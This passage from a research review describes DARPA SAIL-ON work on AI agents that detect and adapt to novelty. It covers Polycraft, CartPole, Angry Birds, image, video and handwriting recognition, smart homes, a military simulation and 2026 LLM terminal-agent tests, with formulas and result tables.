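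A new kind of tree raises the same issue. Muhammad and colleagues explain that if a new tree yields more wood but the old trees are still there, the agent keeps using the old ones. It finishes the task but misses the chance to do it faster. If all the trees were of the new kind, the agent would correctly detect the novelty but have no plan for using them unless it could work out that they were trees.

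### Learning a missing step

To deal with these failures, Muhammad and colleagues proposed two kinds of exploration. In the first, the agent pursues small goals involving the new object, such as breaking a tree while holding a new axe, and corrects its rules if the result differs from what it predicted. In the second, it temporarily assumes a possible explanation and tries something that should work only if the explanation is right, then keeps or discards the explanation depending on the result.

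*A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds* (2024), led by Shivam Goel, describes the group's later architecture, which combines symbolic planning with counterfactual reasoning and reinforcement learning. Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would follow if some fact were different. For example, an agent that can't reach its crafting table because of a fence could check whether it would have a plan if the fence were breakable. If so, trying to break the fence is a sensible experiment. Otherwise, the agent can spend its time on something else.

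Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) developed a way to use reinforcement learning when the agent has no useful explanation to test. They argue that symbolic planners are good at long sequences of actions but depend on an accurate and complete model of the task. In their example, the agent normally gets its materials by breaking trees, until a novelty makes this impossible without an axe. The planner has no rule for using an axe to break trees, so it gets stuck.

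Reinforcement learning can then search for the missing step by trial and error. Once the agent finds a way to get logs, it can return to its plan for the planks, the tap and the rest. This is far easier than learning the whole task again. With ten possible actions, there are 1,000 sequences of three actions but 10^60 sequences of 60. An agent that only has to learn to hold an axe and use it on a tree has a realistic chance of success.

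But this kind of learning starts only when the agent reaches an impasse. If the axe makes trees easier to break but the agent can still break them without it, the original plan works and nothing prompts the agent to experiment. Learning at an impasse therefore helps much more with novelties that block the plan than with those that could shorten it. To find the second kind, an agent has to explore even when its plan seems to be working.

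Exploration can also make an agent fail games it would otherwise have completed. Suppose an agent uses five of 80 changed games for experiments and fails all five. If the novelty made the task impossible without a new tool, and the experiments reveal how to use it, the agent can complete the other 75 games instead of none. If the novelty was only a new wall material, the agent has lost about 6% of its games without any benefit. Muhammad and colleagues expect exploration to be worthwhile when the agent has to repeat the same task many times, as it did in UT Dallas's trials.

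The scores in the table come from the 2021 agent, before the group added reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much these later methods helped. UT Dallas also evaluated the later architecture. Tufts University's *AI capable of handling the unexpected* names Eric Kildebeck and Stephen Goss as both evaluators and co-authors. The people who tested the WOW-agent in CartPole also helped write up its results.

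Pierrick Lorang, a researcher in the same Tufts laboratory, has since applied the combination of planning and reinforcement learning to robotics. In *Breaking Task Impasses Quickly*, Lorang (2026) says that such hybrids often need too much experience, adapt slowly and forget what they learned before. These problems would be especially serious for a robot, because the world doesn't reset after each failed experiment as Polycraft does after each game.

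## Recognising unknown images and activities

An agent that sorts photographs relies for feedback on the limited number of correct labels it can request. It can't experiment, as an agent in Polycraft can by hitting a strange block to see what happens. Its mistakes also have no consequence it can observe, such as losing a game, so it can label a fox as a dog without detecting the error.

DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation page *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes the program's test for images and videos. A server sends the items in small batches. For each batch, the agent gives a probability that the world has changed, and for each item, it gives a probability for every known class and one for "unknown". The agent can flag one photograph of an unfamiliar animal and still report that the trial is normal, because the photograph may be an isolated case. Conversely, slightly lower confidence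 than usual across many images can be good evidence of a change, even if the agent can't tell which images are unfamiliar.

The software also supports a harder test, in which the agent must sort the unknown items into new classes of its own. DARPA's evaluation didn't use this test, according to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*. The public results on learning new classes therefore come from the designers' own tests.

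### Four recognition tasks

| Task | Data | What was new | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet photographs | 5 to 50 classes of object | The designers |
| Video | Kinetics clips of people | 309 activities, added in ten steps | The designers |
| Handwriting | Scanned pages | Characters, writers and page appearance | The designers |
| Smart homes | Sensor readings from four homes | Eight kinds of change | WSU, with hidden novelties |

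Kitware, a software company that led one of the agent teams, recruited Terrance Boult of the University of Colorado Colorado Springs and Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame. Boult's group ran the image tests, and Scheirer's worked on video and handwriting. DARPA also funded the handwriting research, but Holder and colleagues list only image and activity recognition among the program's recognition tasks, so handwriting may not have been part of the formal evaluations. The smart-home task is the third WSU environment, smartenv.

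### Flagging a single image

*Open Issues in Open World Learning* (Scheirer, 2024) describes four steps for recognition tasks: extract features, detect novelty, group the novel items, and add the groups to the model as new classes. The features are a list of numbers that a neural network produces for each image. If the network has learned well, it gives two photographs of goldfish similar numbers, so they lie close together when each image is treated as a point in space.

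The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence. An ordinary classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the classes it knows, and the agent flags an image as unknown if the highest share is below a threshold. This method can miss unknown images because, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-world Machine Learning*, classifiers are often confident about things they were not trained on.

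*The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) instead models how far each class extends. For each known example, the method finds the nearest examples of other classes and halves the distances to them. It then fits a Weibull distribution, the same family that the WOW-agent in CartPole used for its prediction errors. The fitted curve gives the probability that an image at distance d from the example still belongs to its class:

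P(belongs) = exp(−(d ÷ λ)^κ)

Here λ sets how far the class extends, and κ sets how sharply the probability falls around that distance. If λ is 4 and κ is 2, an image at distance 2 has a 78% probability of belonging to the class, one at distance 4 has 37%, and one at distance 8 has 2%. The agent calculates this probability for the stored examples of each class and keeps the highest one per class. If the highest probability is low for every class, the agent flags the image.

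Halving the distance lets two neighbouring classes divide all the space between them, leaving no room for an unknown class there. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) tried other multipliers and found that 0.45 best separated known from unknown images.

### Deciding that the world has changed

Any threshold also flags some familiar images. The same researchers set theirs to accept 95% of known images, so it would wrongly flag about five in every 100. An agent that reported a changed world at the first flag would soon raise a false alarm.

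Suppose the detector also catches 60% of truly unknown images. If u is the share of unknown images, the expected number of flags in a batch of 100 is:

flags = 5 × (1 − u) + 60 × u

This gives 5.6 flags when 1% of the images are unknown, 6.1 when 2% are, and 18.8 when 25% are. Chance moves the count by about two either way. The agent can therefore notice a jump from 1% to 25% in a single batch, but would need about 70 batches to detect a rise from 1% to 2% at two standard deviations.

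Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, built a test for this problem. Each run had 4,000 images in batches of 100. In the first half, 1% of the images were unknown, and in the second half the share was between 2% and 25%. The researchers ran 10,000 tests for each of the 24 shares. An agent had to name the batch in which the mix changed, so reporting too early or too late counted as an error.

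Counting flags discards a lot of information, since an image just above the threshold counts the same as one far above it. The researchers compared the whole distribution of confidence scores in a batch with the normal distribution, using the same divergence formula as the WOW-agent. They also tried averaging only the scores of images that looked clearly novel. All their new methods did significantly better than tracking average confidence. The methods worked about as well with an ordinary classifier's confidence as with the Extreme Value Machine, so an agent doesn't need a special classifier to notice that its inputs have changed.

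### Learning new classes without labels

Flagging an image puts it in a pile of unknowns that may contain several different things. In their open-world learning experiment, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues had the agent sort this pile without any labels:

1. Save the features of each flagged image until there are more than 250.
2. Group them with a clustering method that links nearest neighbours.
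3. Ignore groups with fewer than 20 images.
4. Reject groups whose members are too spread out, since these often mix several classes. Birds and flowers can end up together, for example, because some photographs show both.
5. Add each remaining group to the classifier as a new class, and keep the other images for later.

The agent was trained to recognise the 1,000 classes in the 2012 version of ImageNet, so the researchers needed other classes to serve as unknowns. Earlier studies had counted 360 classes in the 2010 version that were missing from the 2012 one, but many of these were still there under a new name or overlapped with a known class, as "ax" did with "hatchet". The researchers removed those, which left 166 unknown classes.

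Each test had 2,500 known and 2,500 unknown images in random order. The score is:

score = (known images accepted × accuracy + unknown images flagged × grouping score) ÷ all images

Accuracy here covers only the known images that the agent accepted as known. The grouping score is 1 if every group matches exactly one true class. The agent gets no credit for flagging a known image as unknown or accepting an unknown image as known. The table gives the median of five runs for the last 1,000 images.

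| Unknown classes | Images of each | No learning | Learning without labels | Learning with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Learning without labels gave the agent between two fifths and two thirds of the improvement that correct labels gave, which is a good result. The fall in the "no learning" column comes largely from the scoring. An agent that leaves all its unknowns in one group gets a grouping score of 0.33 if the group contains five equally sized classes, but only 0.04 if it contains 50.

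Saving and checking unknown images was less useful when there were many unknown classes. With 50 unknown classes, the first 250 flagged images would include at most about five per class on average, but a group needed 20. In a separate comparison of average scores, the best agent that saved and checked its unknowns scored 0.56 with ten unknown classes, while the best agent that did neither scored 0.48. With 50 classes, the first agent scored 0.44 and the second 0.49.

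Some of the groups that didn't match ImageNet's labels were still reasonable. The agent created one class for tree trunks and another for treetops, while ImageNet divided the same photographs by species or genus. Without labels, the agent couldn't know which division people wanted. The researchers concluded that their score wasn't enough by itself and that people should check the groups.

### New activities in video

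*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* describes a similar test on video. The agent first learned 409 activities. The remaining 309, such as blow-drying hair and swimming with dolphins, arrived in ten steps, mixed with familiar ones. After each step, the agent received labels for none, half or all of the new training clips. When it could get only half, it had to rank the clips by how useful their labels would be. The test had many changes, whereas a SAIL-ON trial has one. Prijatelj and colleagues ran the test themselves to provide simple baselines for others to beat.

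The baseline agents all scored low on measures that correct for the imbalance between known and new clips. At the sixth step, the test set had 4,892 known clips and 163 new ones, so an agent that never reported anything new would be 97% accurate. One agent that received every label called almost everything known.

Grouping the new activities was harder still. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scores were below 0.1, and the best agent, which received no labels, never exceeded 0.4. That agent was also the quickest to flag a new activity, but the researchers suspect this was because it tended to answer "unknown".

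The agents' main weakness was that the researchers had trained the feature networks on the original activities and then frozen them, so the features could leave out details that only mattered for later activities. Labels couldn't fix this, and recognition got worse over the ten steps even for agents that received every label. The researchers also tried the Extreme Value Machine, but on the original activities it was less accurate than a simple classifier, and it used too much memory and time, so they left it out of the later steps.

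### When only the appearance changes

A system that gives new activities new labels should still use the old label for a blurred video of a familiar activity. The researchers therefore altered familiar clips in six ways: blur, visual noise, an upside-down picture, rotation, shifted colours and inverted colours. Both video networks were less accurate on the altered clips. Inverted colours and rotation reduced accuracy the most, while blur hardly affected the better network, TimeSformer. With shifted colours, the other network, X3D, labelled a clip of people marching as "dancing macarena". The test measured wrong labels, so it doesn't show how often an agent would have mistaken the altered clips for new activities.

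Zhu and colleagues write in their review that detectors can mistake known objects in unfamiliar conditions for unknown classes, and that they have the most trouble with unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. A stricter threshold for accepting an object as known catches more of these lookalikes, but it also wrongly flags more known objects in bad light.

Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021), in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty*, avoid part of this trade-off by having the agent identify what the text says, who wrote it and what the page looks like. The agent can then report an unknown writer or a strange background and still read the words. However, a new writer whose style resembles a known writer's is hard to detect, and the agent may read a stain as a letter. The researchers ran more than 55,000 tests and concluded that the approach was feasible but still well short of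 human reading.

The image, video and handwriting results date from 2020 to 2024 and use networks that are now old. Current models would very likely name more of the objects and activities correctly, but that wouldn't show they are better at recognising the unknown. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably already seen people blow-drying their hair. The activity researchers warn that such prior knowledge invalidates the test, because nobody can tell what is new to the model. A fair test of a 2026 model would need classes that could not have been in its training data. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) presents another open-set classifier for human activities.

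### A hidden-novelty test in smart homes

WSU's smart-home test provides the detailed hidden-novelty scores that the image and video work lacks. *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) describes homes with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Each time a reading changed, the agent had to say which of 11 activities the resident was doing, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. The evaluators had no real data on additional activities, so every novelty changed the conditions in which the agent had to recognise familiar activities rather than introducing an unknown class.

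The agent, OTACON, came from Rutgers University and the company Redpoll. It learns a statistical model of normal readings and calculates how surprising each new one is:

surprise = −ln(probability of the reading)

A reading with a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. OTACON looks for a lasting shift in these values, so a single odd reading shouldn't trigger a report. It then estimates when the shift began and retrains its classifier on data collected after that point.

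Each trial covered 200 simulated days based on real recordings, with the change between days 30 and 50. WSU ran 90 trials for each type of novelty. The agent could see its running accuracy for the day, but it received correct labels only after reporting novelty, and then for at most half of its answers. Reporting late therefore also delayed its learning. The last column is OTACON's share of post-novelty performance, where 0.5 means it did no better than a baseline classifier that never retrained.

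| Type | What changed | Detected | False alarms | Delay (days) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Inactive sensors started working | 17% | 0% | 103.0 | 0.51 |
| Agents | The resident's habits moved on by months | 94% | 3% | 13.5 | 0.53 |
| Actions | Another resident's behaviour was mixed in | 90% | 2% | 6.5 | 0.59 |
| Relations | All the sensors in one room stopped working | 17% | 1% | 95.2 | 0.51 |
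| Interactions | Visitors arrived | 91% | 9% | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Environment | Cold weather set off motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 36.5 | 0.53 |
| Goals | The resident pretended to go out | 87% | 0% | 18.7 | 0.54 |
| Events | The day's activities sped up | 22% | 0% | 48.2 | 0.52 |

OTACON missed most of the changes to objects, relations and events, but these hardly affected its accuracy. It was much better at detecting changes in who was at home and how they behaved. The number of false alarms seems to have depended on the home. OTACON raised one false alarm in 360 trials in the home used for the object, relation, goal and event changes, but ten in 90 trials in the home used for the cold-weather change.

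The clearest sign of adaptation came when another resident's behaviour was mixed in. OTACON's share rose from 0.52 in the first 10% of changed days to 0.62 in the last 10%. Its accuracy started at 79% of the baseline's normal level and averaged 118% over the whole changed period. The 118% overstates the recovery, because OTACON's classifier was often slightly better than the baseline before the change, and the second resident's data gave it more chances to classify activities.

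The evaluators compared OTACON with two standard methods for detecting drift. One, which looks for a rise in the classifier's errors, raised false alarms in 76% to 100% of trials even after tuning, because accuracy varied so much from day to day. The other looks for changes in the features. It detected the cold-weather change in 90% of trials, compared with OTACON's 57%, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Cold weather affected motion sensors all over the house, which suits a method that reports drift only when many features change. But this method raised false alarms in more than 60% of trials with five of the other seven types of change.

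The evaluators also retrained a classifier after each day, with labels available from the start, to see how much OTACON lost by waiting for labels. OTACON came close to this classifier on most novelties and beat it when another resident's behaviour was mixed in. Both had plenty of labels, though. The agent made from a few hundred to more than 1,000 classifications a day, so a 50% budget could mean asking someone to confirm hundreds of activities daily. A lower budget, which the software allows, would be a more realistic test for a home where the resident has to supply the labels.

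## Whether one agent could handle several environments

SAIL-ON required each agent to work in three environments and a military simulation. A team could meet this requirement with one program that detects and adapts to changes in any environment it is connected to, or it could build a largely new agent for each environment and keep only the general idea. The difference matters because anyone who wants to use the agent elsewhere has to rebuild whatever doesn't transfer.

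HYDRA is a good test of whether one agent could handle several environments. Its designers, from the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University, describe what they wrote for CartPole, Angry Birds and Polycraft. Some of them later helped apply it to the military simulation.

### How HYDRA notices a change

HYDRA plans with a model of its environment written in PDDL+, according to *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. This planning language can describe both the agent's actions and changes the agent doesn't cause. In Angry Birds, launching a bird is an action, the bird's flight is a process that continues over time, and its collision with a block is an event. A general-purpose planner called Nyx looks for actions that should reach the goal according to the model.

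After carrying out a plan, HYDRA simulates the same actions in its model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. It combines the differences into an inconsistency score:

C = (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …) ÷ n

Here d₀, d₁ and so on are the distances between the predicted and observed states at each step, and n is the number of steps. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because small errors build up during a simulation. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the distances at three steps are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The score is (0.01 + 0.018 + 0.0324) ÷ 3, or about 0.020. In CartPole, HYDRA ignores scores below 0.009, so it would treat this one as a sign of novelty.

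HYDRA also checks for objects it can't classify. In Angry Birds, a third check compares the points from each shot with a neural network's prediction. The designers measured how well this prediction error separated changed shots from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting birds and 0.87 when a butterfly added health to nearby pigs, but only 0.53 for a storm that pushed birds around.

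### Repairing the mass of a cart

In one CartPole test, the designers raised the cart's mass from 1 to 10. HYDRA pushes the cart with a force of 10. If we ignore the pole, HYDRA's model predicts an acceleration of 10 ÷ 1 = 10, but the heavier cart accelerates at 10 ÷ 10 = 1. The predicted and actual positions soon differ enough that the inconsistency score passes the threshold.

HYDRA then looks for a change to its model that would have predicted what happened. It doesn't need to play another episode to test an idea. It changes one number, simulates the recorded pushes again and recalculates the score. The designers had set the step size for the cart's mass at 1, so the search reached this repair after nine steps:

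mass in the model = 1 + (9 × 1) = 10

inconsistency score = 0.0068

The score is below 0.009, so the search stops and HYDRA plans its next episode for a cart with a mass of 10. Anyone can read the repair and see what HYDRA concluded, which isn't possible with a retrained neural network.

One episode may not be enough to identify the right number. Lowering the force of a push from 10 to 1 also takes nine steps and gives the cart nearly the same acceleration. The two explanations differ mainly in how much the swinging pole moves the cart. HYDRA therefore checks its repair against later episodes and sometimes revises it.

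When several repairs are possible, the search favours those with fewer steps. HYDRA can adjust 14 numbers in CartPole, each up or down. If each repair changes only one number, HYDRA can test every repair of up to nine steps in 14 × 2 × 9 = 252 simulations. Allowing combinations makes the search much larger. For the heavy cart, the single-number search took an average of 1.34 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for the unrestricted search. Searching one number at a time assumes a single cause, which suited SAIL-ON because each trial contained one novelty.

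### Results in three games

The designers ran the following tests themselves, on publicly available novelties that they expected HYDRA to handle.

With the heavy cart, HYDRA's performance fell to about 40% of the maximum but returned to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes. The performance of a reinforcement-learning agent that kept training after the change fell to about 20% and had recovered to only about 40% after 300 episodes. When the designers doubled the force of each push to 20, HYDRA estimated it at 20 or 21.

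Changes in gravity were less of a problem. When gravity doubled, HYDRA's performance hardly changed and it attempted no repairs. At four times normal gravity, it did slightly worse and attempted a repair in 30% of trials. At eight times normal, the pole became uncontrollable, so no repair could help.

These CartPole tests were probably easier than the one the WOW-agent faced. The learning agents in the comparison received only ten numbers as input, so the designers had apparently left out the flying balls. Without collisions, HYDRA's inconsistency score stayed at zero in normal episodes, and any change in the physics was easy to detect.

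In Angry Birds, HYDRA faced stronger gravity, which made its birds fall short. It recovered by the 28th level of a 30-level trial, about 20 levels after the change, though recovery time varied a lot across the five trials.

Another Angry Birds test required HYDRA to change its strategy rather than adjust a number. HYDRA normally shoots first at the pig it can hit with the lowest shot. In the changed levels, hitting that pig made a platform collapse, and the falling blocks shielded the other pig. After repeated failures, HYDRA moves its first target to the end of the list, which raised its success rate from zero to about 50%. The rate was still lower than before the levels changed because the pig on the platform was hard to hit and HYDRA had only two birds.

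In one Polycraft test, trees yielded two, three or five times as many logs as usual. HYDRA corrected the yield in its model after one game, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 because it needed to chop less. OpenMIND could not yet learn this kind of change. The novelty was present from the first game, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

HYDRA's high detection rate on hidden novelties in the 2021 AIBirds competition is better evidence, although HYDRA was slow to report them. The published version reports a novelty only after a score has exceeded its threshold for more than three levels in a row. If the 2021 version had a similar rule, that would explain part of the delay.

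### What people had to write for each game

| Part | CartPole | Angry Birds | Polycraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure a mismatch | Position of the cart and angle of the pole | 50 points per pig wrongly predicted alive or dead, plus the error in the bird's greatest height | Differences in the number of objects, plus other weighted differences |
| Threshold | 0.009 | 10 | 2 |
| Numbers HYDRA can repair | 14 | Gravity, launch speed, pigs' health | Yields of logs, platinum, diamonds and saplings |
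| Tasks | Keep the pole up | Choose which pig to shoot first | Craft, trade, explore rooms, open chests, mine unknown objects |
| Hint for the planner | Prefer small pole angles | Prefer paths close to pigs | Prefer states with more of the required items |

The designers also wrote a separate PDDL+ model of each game. For Angry Birds, they trained an object classifier on about 13,000 examples and the score predictor on about 15,000. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) adds that HYDRA needed background facts the game doesn't provide, such as the mass of each bird.

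HYDRA's three agents did share the planner, the comparison of predictions with observations, and the repair search, but moving HYDRA to a new environment still takes an expert who understands that environment well. Coltrane similarly combined a general search for changes to its model with rules of thumb specific to Monopoly.

The most important thing people have to supply is the list of numbers HYDRA can repair, because it can't repair anything else. HYDRA can learn that a tree yields four logs, but not that chopping one now requires an axe, since that would add a condition to an action. The designers acknowledge this limit and were working on repairs that add or remove conditions and effects. By their count, HYDRA had detected and adapted to two of the eight types of novelty on their list (changed attributes, and changes that affect everything, such as a change in gravity) and had detected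 two more without adapting to them.

### Why the program added a military simulation

None of the games resembled the military missions DARPA had in mind. Chadwick and colleagues, who mapped SAIL-ON's novelty types to military situations, explain that real combat records are often too scarce or unreliable to train an AI system on, so researchers must use simulators. To show why novelty matters, they cite the 1999 air campaign against Serbia, where missiles and anti-aircraft guns forced NATO aircraft to fly higher than planned, which made targets harder to find.

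In their basic scenario, an agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store without being hit by missiles from two launchers. An agent that doesn't notice the missiles' range has increased keeps sending aircraft along the same route and losing them. Each type of novelty has examples in this scenario:

| Type | Military example |
|---|---|
| Objects | A civilian town or embassy stands near the target |
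| Agents | Enemy missiles fly further |
| Actions | A missile launcher starts to move |
| Relations | A launcher stands in more difficult terrain |
| Interactions | The target becomes harder to destroy |
| Environment | Nobody may fire in certain zones |
| Goals | Launchers hunt the jet instead of defending the store |
| Events | An enemy fighter appears during the mission |

Each simulated mission, or *battle*, corresponds to one instance, and a sequence of battles, or *campaign*, corresponds to a trial. Chadwick and colleagues planned to give an agent 1 point for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for turning back safely, and 0 for exceeding the time limit or for losing aircraft without destroying the target. They treat 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty, but an agent that turned back in every battle would score 0.5 without detecting anything.

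### HYDRA on a military mission

*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a HYDRA-based agent in two military simulators. The agent had to destroy a radar station and bring its aircraft home. The designers ran the test themselves, and four of them had also helped Chadwick map the military novelties.

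The move required changes to the supposedly general part of HYDRA. The aircraft acted at the same time and the simulator's timing was irregular, so the agent couldn't match each predicted step with an observed one. Chao and colleagues had the agent compare only the predicted and actual end of each battle. They also added a memory of earlier repairs so that the agent wouldn't keep returning to the same explanation when searching for bad weather along its route.

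These are the results in the more realistic simulator:

| Novelty | Detected | False alarms | Target destroyed | Aircraft survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (a protected site near the target) | 100% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Agent (longer missile range) | 100% | 22% | 9% | 64% |
| Relation (a tougher target) | 100% | 17% | 64% | 93% |
| Environment (severe weather) | 94% | 0% | 71% | 100% |

The last two columns cover only battles after the change. A baseline agent never destroyed the target in those battles, so HYDRA helped. The 5% in the first row is a good result because the right response was to abort. HYDRA learned about the protected site from a news report after hitting it once, and called off every later mission. With the longer missile range, it detected the change but rarely completed the mission.

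The percentages for each novelty match whole numbers of battles in a single 20-battle campaign. They correspond to two false alarms in nine normal battles and one destroyed target in 11 changed battles for the longer missile range, and to one false alarm in six normal battles for the tougher target. Under SAIL-ON's scoring, neither campaign would count as a correct detection because of those false alarms, despite the 100% in the table.

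In normal battles, HYDRA raised two false alarms in one campaign and one in the other, and it also failed to destroy the target the same number of times in each. An agent that compares only the end of a battle with its prediction will probably report novelty when a mission fails through bad luck. Chao and colleagues say their model didn't yet account for all the normal variation in this simulator.

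In the simpler simulator, the agent detected all six types of novelty that Chadwick and colleagues tried and raised no false alarms. After three of the changes, it destroyed the target every time, but only half of its aircraft survived. Their scoring system does not define a score for a mission that destroys the target but loses an aircraft.

#### The right response to the wrong diagnosis

Chao and colleagues chose what the agent could repair: bad-weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, the range of enemy missiles, and the damage each enemy could take. Four of their six novelties changed something on this list; the exceptions were enemy aircraft with a new patrol area and an advanced enemy jet.

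The agent handled those two by accident. After losing an aircraft, it wrongly concluded that the enemy's missiles had a longer range and took a wider route around the launcher, which also avoided the enemy jets. This fits Holder and colleagues' conclusion that characterising a novelty didn't help agents adapt much. But the detour worked only because the jets were near the launcher. In SAIL-ON's final phase, DARPA also expected agents to name the type of novelty, and here the agent would have named the wrong one.

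Holder and colleagues give no scores from the program's own military evaluation. For military research, they cite only the paper by Chadwick and colleagues and an earlier version of the one by Chao and colleagues. It is unclear whether DARPA has released the scores elsewhere. Checking the generality requirement would also require hidden-novelty scores for a single agent across three environments and the military simulation, and no such set appears to be public.

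### Language-model agents on changed computers

Large language models offer a different route to generality, because one LLM can attempt many tasks without anyone writing a model of each task. Several 2026 studies test agents built on LLMs by disturbing their tools, files or other working conditions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to SAIL-ON's idea of novelty, because it looks for an assumption that a successful solution relies on and then makes that assumption false.

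The agents complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. GPT-5.5 first solves the normal task several times. The researchers' software, which also runs on GPT-5.5, then lists what the solutions relied on and changes one of those things. For example, if a solution saves its result in a certain folder, the software might make that folder read-only. It keeps the changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 can solve the task at least once without being told about the change.

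#### How the test differs from SAIL-ON

| | SAIL-ON | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the change comes | Partway through a sequence | Before the task begins |
| Source of expectations | Practice in the normal environment | The model's general training |
| Chances to learn | Many changed instances | One task, with no memory of other attempts |
| Reporting novelty | Required | Not required |
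| Effect of the change | Harmful, helpful or none | Always breaks a known solution |

Singh and colleagues tested other organisations' models on changes those organisations hadn't seen, so their test resembles an evaluation team's hidden-novelty test. But it measures recovery within one task and gives no false alarm rate. The models also had little need to search for the change, since between 91% and 99% of attempts ran into the changed part. A SAIL-ON agent could play a whole trial without taking the action that would reveal a new rule.

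The selection favours GPT-5.5, because the set contains only tasks it had already solved in both forms. Its scores are therefore less informative than the other models'.

#### Results

The researchers used 345 pairs of normal and changed tasks from three collections, and each model attempted every task five times. Each cell gives the success rate on normal tasks, then on changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
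|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% → 75% | 93% → 72% | 89% → 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% → 62% | 65% → 40% | 76% → 47% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 93% → 75% | 84% → 58% | 74% → 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% → 74% | 70% → 49% | 66% → 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% → 29% | 53% → 18% | 28% → 13% |
| Grok-4.20 | 72% → 36% | 48% → 17% | 40% → 17% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 65% → 24% | 32% → 10% | 21% → 7% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, partly because the researchers kept only changes that broke a working solution. The differences between models are more informative. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at normal tasks but about 12 points worse at changed ones. Being good at the normal task was not enough to handle the changes, although it accounted for most of the 2023 Monopoly agent's success.

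Telling the models exactly what had changed recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance on Endless Terminals.

The models often noticed the problem without working out its cause. A GPT-5.5 judge reviewed each attempt and found that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of them. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 79% and revised its approach in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated the command that had failed.

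This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON's finding that characterisation did little to help adaptation. The tasks may explain the difference. A pilot can avoid an unseen jet by staying away from the whole area, but an agent that can't save a file usually has to find out why. The terminal results also show only a correlation, and a more capable model may be better at both diagnosis and repair.

More reasoning effort helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 42% at low effort to 62% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

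Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether it could learn to adapt. Ordinary training raised its success rate from 36% to 57% on normal Endless Terminals tasks but only from 7% to 11% on changed ones. When half of the training tasks contained changes, success on changed tasks rose to between 28% and 30%. It reached 38% when the model also had to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

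The same software produced the changes in practice and in the test, so the model could learn what kinds of change to expect, much as SAIL-ON's agent teams could learn from the novelties USC released between evaluations. On changed TB-Lite tasks, which came from a different collection, adding changes to the practice tasks raised the success rate only from 2.7% to between 4% and 5%.

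## Which novelties agents missed, and whether missing them mattered

The terminal agents had little chance of overlooking a change, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a working solution. SAIL-ON's agents could finish a whole trial without encountering the change, and they missed many novelties. Outsiders can't count these misses by cause, because evaluators usually kept the missed novelties secret. Peng and colleagues say that USC withheld the novelties their Monopoly agent missed to prevent them from tailoring its detector to those novelties and inflating later scores. Most public information about the causes comes from designers who worked out afterwards where their agents had gone wrong.

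### Why agents missed changes

The best-documented reason agents missed novelties is that some changes show only when the agent does something it never does. The 2023 Arizona State and Tufts agent missed 20% of hard relation novelties in Monopoly, and Thai and colleagues attribute this to rules that affect only a player who owns a certain set. USC's difficulty grades made such misses more likely. With an easy action novelty, the agent could take the new action from the start. With a medium one, it could learn of the action by watching other players. A hard one appeared only in specific circumstances, so the agent might have to explore to find it. Watching the three opponents often won't reveal a hard novelty, because they follow fixed strategies and never try moves outside them.

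The Tufts agent in Polycraft never picked up a new tool that was off its route. In a test by its designers, Coltrane never detected a higher charge that appeared only on certain cards. These cases are enough to say that agents routinely missed such novelties, although the same Tufts laboratory worked on two of the three agents.

Agents also missed changes to things they didn't keep track of. In hidden-novelty tests, the Tufts agent ignored the material of Polycraft's boundary walls, and the WOW-agent in CartPole combined its data about the balls in a way that hid patterns between them. The explanation for the WOW-agent is less certain, because its designers were guessing what WSU had changed. This kind of miss is predictable, since an agent can't detect a change in something it has no expectations about.

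Some changes may never appear in the agent's inputs. Musliner and colleagues summarise Langley's definition of novelty as "detectable, sudden, persistent changes" to the environment. By that definition, a change that never appears in the inputs isn't a novelty, so it would be unfair to count it as a miss. The Polycraft walls still count as a novelty, because the agent could ask for the name of every block.

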